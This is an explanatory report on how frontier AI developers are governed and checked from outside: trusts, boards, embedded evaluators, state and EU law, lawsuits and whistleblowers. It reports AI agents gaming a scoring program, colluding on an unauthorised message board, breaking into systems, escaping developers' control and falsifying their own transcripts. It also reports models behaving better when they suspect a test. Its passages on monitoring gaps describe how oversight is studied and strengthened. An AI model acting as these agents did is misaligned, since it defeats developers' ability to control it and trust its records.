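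The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. OpenAI's lawyers also showed that Musk had agreed in 2018 that it would probably need a for-profit arm, and he now owns a competitor. The case suggests that donors are poorly placed to protect a mission, because a company can change gradually over several years and the time limit for suing may run out before anyone is sure it has broken its promise.

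### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to be a guardian independent of its managers and investors. The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. The Trust holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

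The Trust has been slow to use this power. It gained the right to appoint a majority sooner than planned because Anthropic raised money quickly, but Trust-appointed directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics. Fried and Reiter list the four as Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Jay Kreps, a software executive; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Not counting her, the Trust's appointees are three of the seven directors.

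The Trust has also lost some of its expertise in AI safety. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher and one of the first trustees, left in April 2024. By January 2026 only three of the five seats were filled, none of them by an alignment researcher.

The trustees can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, and they can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace them with people who would. The company could go ahead with the decision before they managed either. Before the listing, some decisions also needed the support of 61 per cent of the directors or of one director chosen by investors. The Trust's four appointees made up only 57 per cent of the board. The agreement that set out these decisions was private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether dismissing the chief executive was among them.

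Stockholders could also overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, describes a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time, but Anthropic didn't publish the figure. The Trust had some protection because changing its powers in the certificate also needed the support of 75 per cent of the board, but Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement itself.

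Fried calls this arrangement a "kill switch" and thinks it makes the Trust workable, because trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that Anthropic has never shown the Trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The feature both describe can reasonably reassure investors, but it should not reassure people who rely on the Trust to stop a profitable and dangerous product.

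Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of the OpenAI crisis telling investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But a board that could not cause such a crisis might also be unable to stop a determined chief executive.

### What the November 2026 listing changed

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it gave its seven founders control of a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose. A company called Founder LLC holds the share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can outvote Dario Amodei. Public shareholders have the other 49.9 per cent, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. The founders own only about 9 per cent of the company, based on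 the shareholdings in the prospectus and the offer price.

The Trust can still elect and remove a majority of the board, so Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan, who heads a drug company, knows a lot about testing products before selling them.

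The listing made Anthropic harder for outside investors to control. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the voting structure could make it harder to remove directors or force an unwanted merger. That helps the company resist shareholders who want it to release a model sooner, but it doesn't help anyone resist the founders, who run the company and whose fortunes depend on its success. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor fears that founder control could effectively overtake the Trust's power.

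Anyone judging the Trust today should find out whether the stockholders' failsafe survived the listing and which shares count towards it. If the founders' special share counts, public shareholders can't reach even a simple majority without the founders, so nobody can use the failsafe unless at least four founders agree. If only ordinary shares count, the founders' 9 per cent could not block a majority of, say, 85 per cent. Large investment funds could then still abolish the Trust, but they would need almost all the other shareholders to join them.

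### DeepMind's attempt at independence, and the companies without guardians

DeepMind tried to get a written guarantee of outside oversight before Google bought it. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the ethics and safety board that Google promised in 2014 met only once, at SpaceX headquarters. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that DeepMind's work would instead go through an ethics review by a group made up mainly of senior Google executives.

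Google had little reason to agree. It owned all of DeepMind and had recently written off a £1.1 billion loan to the laboratory, which had lost £477 million in 2019. The founders' best chance to secure an independent board was before the sale, when Google still needed their consent. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI teams, which made separation even less likely. Staff councils now review the laboratory's riskiest work, but their members are Google employees.

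| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could overrule the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, or the Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses most, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The board, or the Trust by replacing directors |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders; its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half the votes | Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board |
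| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | Only directors whom he can replace |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX, which owns it | Only directors whom he can replace |
| Safe Superintelligence | Its founders and investors | No outside guardian |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* points out that SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's spread it among seven founders. It also gives Meta as an example of what founder control can cost. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

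Sutskever took part in the best-known attempt by a board to restrain an AI company, but he didn't give his own company an outside guardian. Gioino notes that Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman in 2023, made the same choice at her start-up. They may have concluded that outside guardians do more harm than good, or found it easier to raise money without them. Either way, Safe Superintelligence's caution depends on Sutskever and the people who fund him.

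### Ethics boards and internal audit

A company can add checks, such as an ethics board, without changing who owns it. Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier argued in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023) that a board's value depends on its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making rules and resources. The decision-making rules matter most for stopping a release, because a company can ignore a board that only gives advice. Meta's Oversight Board, funded by a separate trust, can make binding decisions about individual posts but cannot hold back an AI model.

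Choosing members can also be difficult. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after thousands of employees objected to one member's views on transgender people and immigration. A company that is already controversial when it creates a board may struggle to find members whom both its staff and its critics accept.

Another weakness is that directors rely mostly on managers for information. An internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board, and checks whether the company's controls work as managers claim. Schuett proposed in 2023 that frontier developers set up such teams, arguing that they could find flaws in risk management, give directors more accurate information and offer employees someone to approach with concerns. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked before June 2026 who was allowed to dismiss a monitoring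 alert, and whether anyone senior would hear about it.

Banks and many other large companies already have internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt an existing practice. But auditors can become too friendly with the managers they check, and at an AI company they would probably own shares too. They also can't stop anything themselves, so an audit helps only if the directors are willing to act on it. It would add little at a company whose chief executive can replace the directors. The White House accord includes a promise of a similar internal team, and outsiders could ask whether that team reports to the independent directors or through the chief executive.

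### Power that nobody sees in use

Defenders of these structures can argue that a good one rarely leads to a public dispute. If a chief executive knows the board would refuse to release an unsafe model, he won't propose releasing one. Trustees can also raise concerns privately, avoiding a public fight that would alarm staff and customers and help competitors. Fried expects Anthropic's Trust to work this way, with trustees who "push things in a certain direction" and back off before investors remove them.

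Ben & Jerry's gives this defence some support, because its directors and Unilever settled their disputes privately for about two decades. But those years didn't show what would happen when the two sides disagreed about something very important to both. Outsiders can't tell a board that quietly prevents bad decisions from one that approves everything.

Companies could show how much influence their safety bodies have without revealing secrets. The court that reviews secret surveillance requests in the United States publishes how many it changes or rejects each year. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's Trust could also publish how often they asked for a delay or a stronger safeguard, and how often the company complied. A body that reported no requests year after year would not necessarily be useless, but its members would have to explain why they made none.

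Former directors and trustees are another source of information. The public learned how little OpenAI's board knew about ChatGPT partly because Toner described it after she left. Before relying on a board or trust that has never visibly used its power, a reader should ask whether its members are free to talk about their work after they leave.

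## Checking a developer from outside

Directors and trustees get most of their information from the managers they oversee, and they seldom speak in public, so outsiders need ways to look for themselves. An external check is any means by which people outside a company can verify or enforce its promises. The main checks on AI developers differ in who does the checking, what they can see and publish, and what they can force a company to do.

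| Check | Who looks | What they can see | What they may publish | What they can compel | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Groups the developer invites in | Some or most of what staff see | Their conclusions, minus redactions | Nothing | The developer narrows the questions |
| State safety laws | State officials | Company policies and incident reports | Anonymous yearly summaries | Fines, through a court | The company writes the policy it has to follow |
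| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Documents and, on request, the model | Its decisions, without trade secrets | Fixes, fines, withdrawal from sale | Models used only in-house may escape it |
| Lawsuits | Prosecutors or victims | Whatever a judge orders the company to hand over | Evidence filed in open court | Payments and changes in practice | They come after the harm and take years |
| Whistleblowers | Employees | Whatever they work on | Little, without legal risk | Nothing directly | They keep quiet or lose their jobs |

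### What METR could establish about the Hugging Face attack

The most detailed outside investigation of a developer so far followed the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits.

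OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. At first they had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, covering agents that had used the message board where the attack developed. They also had a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

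From this they established that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the program that scored their test worked, not to steal the answers. This supports Amodei's account of the attack over the Center for AI Safety's.

The researchers could also test whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

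The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, only ask for data. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were.

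There was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model had made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. The agents made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had lied to them but could not rule it out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a broad description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The researchers wrote that, apart from redactions they marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their wording and redaction decisions.

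In July, METR had listed what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. OpenAI provided most of the transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, but not the main model or the training data. The investigators could therefore say what had happened, but not why it had happened or how likely it was to happen again. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can subpoena records and publish its findings without the airline's permission.

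### Anthropic's agreement with METR

METR got better terms from Anthropic in October. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

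Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for one narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, which studies biological risks |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

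This is much more access than OpenAI offered METR in the summer, mainly because the evaluators don't have to agree a list of questions in advance. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment. But METR can't delay a release or a training run. It can only publish a warning, which others may or may not act on.

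The permitted redactions can also cover the most important evidence, as they did in METR's autumn study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

The team's small size is another weakness. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week" because companies so rarely volunteer for such scrutiny. Both can be right. Six people with good access will learn more than 60 without it, but they may not review everything, so the public shouldn't take their silence on a subject as approval.

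### Who controls the findings, and who chooses the reviewers

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October both companies were asking for strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work.

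By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. It told Reuters the report of its demands didn't accurately describe all its negotiations, and that reviewers it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It kept a right to approve reports by new reviewers. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting minimum conditions for outside evaluations. They want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. METR also asked for private interviews with staff and for evaluators to say publicly what they were not allowed to see.

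METR doesn't take payment from the companies for these assessments, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 during the August investigation. It can afford this policy because of its donors. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over six months. But the companies still choose which evaluators get access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

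An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice and payment of auditors can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but 59 per cent actually did.

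For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. METR is also better protected than auditors were under Gujarat's old system, because it doesn't depend on fees. But AI companies could easily copy the trial's system by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the reviewers.

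### How OpenAI has kept its matching promise

On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. OpenAI had already run a trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they hadn't verified the company's fixes.

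Around the start of October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with losing their jobs. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs. Security staff found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. The three said they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

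Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the firings were fair, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators, who learn a great deal from informal conversations.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, who may speak only to staff OpenAI has approved |
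| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. However, it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo proves it independently.

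These are real investigations by capable organisations, and no law forced OpenAI to allow them, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, points out that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Transluce may study how test results affect release decisions in early 2027. OpenAI described the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge.

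Google and Meta have also given METR access, though more briefly. In February and March 2026, both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a trial for which each company provided its most capable internal models. xAI didn't take part. METR describes the trial in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they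 use internally.

The law is weaker than its first drafts. An earlier version would have required developers to undergo outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. The maximum penalty for each violation was also cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Anthropic, with recent quarterly revenue of $17 billion, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

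Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and may not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

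The agents did look for ways to falsify their own records. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, or that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour. The state could answer that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

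Both laws mainly make a company's published policy legally binding. This makes it riskier to ignore the policy, but the company still writes it.

### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU AI Act gives officials more power. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when more than 10²⁵ calculations are used in training, must test those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to its source code. It can order a company to fix a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At a turnover of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's quarterly figure, the maximum would be about $2 billion.

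Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The act may soon face its first serious test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, after break-ins by the companies' agents. But the act exempts some research and testing done before a product goes on sale, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside its reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If the lawyers are right, Europe can inspect the models that companies sell but not the more powerful ones they use for research.

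### The bills before Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute both test models, but only by agreement with the companies. This can work well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American centre found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. But a company that expected bad results could decline to take part.

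By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in Transformer, an AI policy publication. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
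- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties without anyone intending it. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would do most to fix the weaknesses of voluntary evaluation, because a company couldn't choose its evaluators or dismiss them. It also has the most demanding terms, including a power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and only one Republican backs it.

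### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees see things that inspectors and evaluators don't know to ask about. SB 53 bans developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the person who made a report what the company has done about it.

The protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators dropped contractors from the bill. The law also protects only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee who took a concern to METR without permission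 could still lose their job.

The European Union extended its whistleblower protections to violations of the AI Act in August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a national law for AI workers in May 2025. Lawmakers could close the largest gap in California's whistleblower protections by adding approved evaluators to the list of people employees may tell.

Until then, anyone with a concern should get legal advice first, use only the channels the law names, and take no confidential files. The attorney general is one of those channels, and Bonta's office has asked people with relevant information about OpenAI to come forward.

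### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company signed its agreements with evaluators. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes his two claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

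OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The state wants $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, but the court could count misleading statements separately and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a judge to order changes in its practices. The order would matter most, because OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it ignored it.

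A lawsuit can also uncover facts that no evaluator could obtain. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office had already served a subpoena and said that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions. If the case goes ahead, his lawyers can question employees under oath and ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents. The state may learn, for example, who decided to let the test continue after the June alert.

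But nuisance cases are slow and unpredictable. Several California counties and cities used the same theory against makers of lead paint in a case that began in 2000. They won $1.15 billion at trial and settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. At today's pace, a developer could release dozens of models before a case over the first one ended.

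A company that expects to pay for break-ins will spend money to prevent them. Liability is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

### Lessons from chemicals, aircraft and banks

After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care. Members of the trade association had to adopt the programme's principles, but in the early years nobody outside checked whether they did, and the association didn't punish those who fell short. Voluntary AI safety frameworks started with roughly the same lack of outside checks and penalties.

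Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic-release figures that plants must report to the federal government, covering about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Members of the programme improved more slowly than other companies.

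Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later studied 3,278 plants and found that joining the programme raised pollution at a company's plants by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside it. Membership may have protected companies from criticism without making them change. The researchers could compare the plants only because the law made every plant report the same kind of figures. AI developers publish different measurements on different schedules, so nobody could yet do a similar study of safety frameworks.

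Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when inspectors work for the company they inspect. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. By November 2016 it had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. Boeing had made a new flight control system much more powerful during development, and some of the officials who decided how to train pilots didn't know. The system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

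The White House accord's internal checking teams have the same weakness, because their members depend on the company for their careers. The FAA still had a power that no AI evaluator has, and it used that power to ground the MAX for 20 months and make Boeing fix it.

Anthropic makes a flattering comparison between METR's role and that of resident bank examiners, the officials who work full time inside the largest American banks. In 2012 a single regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. Examiners can look at almost any record, they commit a crime if they leak what they learn, and their agency can order a bank to change. Banks pay for the examiners through compulsory fees but can't choose them.

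Research on banks suggests that close supervision helps. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of similar size in other districts. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and didn't grow more slowly.

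But examiners also miss things or fail to act on what they find. Traders in JPMorgan's London office lost $6.2 billion in 2012 despite the 65 examiners. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it; they had seen many of its problems but hadn't made it fix them. Better access for AI evaluators will likewise achieve little unless somebody has the power and the will to act on their reports.

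### Reasons outside checks might not work

Companies say that evaluators could leak secrets, and the risk is real. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. But inspectors already see the secrets of banks and aircraft makers. Evaluators can work on company machines that never leave the building, and a law could punish them for leaks, as the law already does for bank examiners.

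Secrecy conflicts most with oversight when the secret itself affects safety. The researchers OpenAI fired had warned that new model designs could be harder to understand and control. Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR. An evaluator who can't see a design can still test whether today's monitoring works, but can't tell whether the next model will make that monitoring useless. Companies could let a few cleared reviewers see the designs and publish only a yes or no on that question.

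Few people can do this work. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025, investigated OpenAI and tested new models from both. If it made a systematic mistake, few others would notice. Governments are further behind. California's attorney general announced only in late 2025 that he would hire an AI expert, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Higher pay and steady funding would help. Evaluators can also use AI to read more than people can, but the August investigation showed how hard it is to check an AI assistant's work.

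A model can cause trouble in settings that testing before release doesn't cover. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and less than two weeks later copies of that model joined the message board. The copies were running with some safeguards off, so this doesn't show that the evaluation was wrong.

Models may also notice that they are in a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's report on the model, Apollo had found no flagrant misconduct but didn't think the results would reveal much, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

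Evaluators can partly get round this by reading records of a model's everyday work, where there is no test to notice. That requires access from inside the company, which is one of the best arguments for embedding evaluators there. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose transcripts they read had falsified small parts of those transcripts, so developers need to protect the records from the models too.

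One form of regulatory capture is a rule that favours large companies. SB 53 largely avoids this because its heaviest duties don't apply to small ones. Officials might also go easy on an industry that their state depends on. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that when state and federal supervisors took turns examining the same banks, the federal ones downgraded them almost twice as often.

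California has a similar reason to be lenient, since the AI boom has helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but he might have to weigh the next case against the jobs and taxes at stake. Evaluators might soften their reports to keep their access or get a job at the company later. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators could adopt the same rule.

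Rules also fall behind the technology. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than SB 53's threshold, so the law may not cover some of the most capable models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but legislators would still have to act on them. Broad laws stay useful for longer because they don't depend on technical details. Bonta can use the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, even though it is decades older than ChatGPT, because it bans unfair and misleading conduct in general. A good system would combine such general duties with technical thresholds that officials can change quickly.

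### Matching each promise to a check

| Promise | Check that could verify it | Evidence to ask for | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or model report | Anyone with an archive, backed by state law | Dated copies of each version | Yes |
| Follow the framework | An embedded evaluator, or a state attorney general | The evaluator's written opinion on compliance | Partly, at Anthropic; OpenAI's evaluators don't cover it |
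| Block dangerous requests | Outside testers and government institutes | Results from the version on sale | Yes |
| Keep models from deceiving their developer | An embedded evaluator | Records of ordinary internal use, not just tests | Partly, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Report serious incidents | Victims, whistleblowers and regulators | Dates of discovery and disclosure | Partly, because legal definitions are narrow |
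| Spend a share of computing power on safety | An accountant with technical help | Records of chip use and a fixed definition of safety work | Not yet |
| Wait before using a new model for research | An embedded evaluator | The date training ended and the model's first jobs | Yes, if the company agrees |
| Keep models easy to monitor | A cleared reviewer who can see the design | A yes or no on each new design | No |
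| Protect models from theft | Security specialists, ideally from government | A summary of attempted break-ins and repairs | Partly, and mostly in private |
| Limit military uses | Contract auditors and the customer's own inspectors | The contract terms and a log of uses | Rarely |
| Slow down if rivals do | Inspectors with access to every company | Records of large training runs at all of them | No, without a law or treaty |
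| Stop if AI can't be made safe | Directors and whistleblowers, then a court | A written statement of what result would trigger the stop | No, until a company publishes one |
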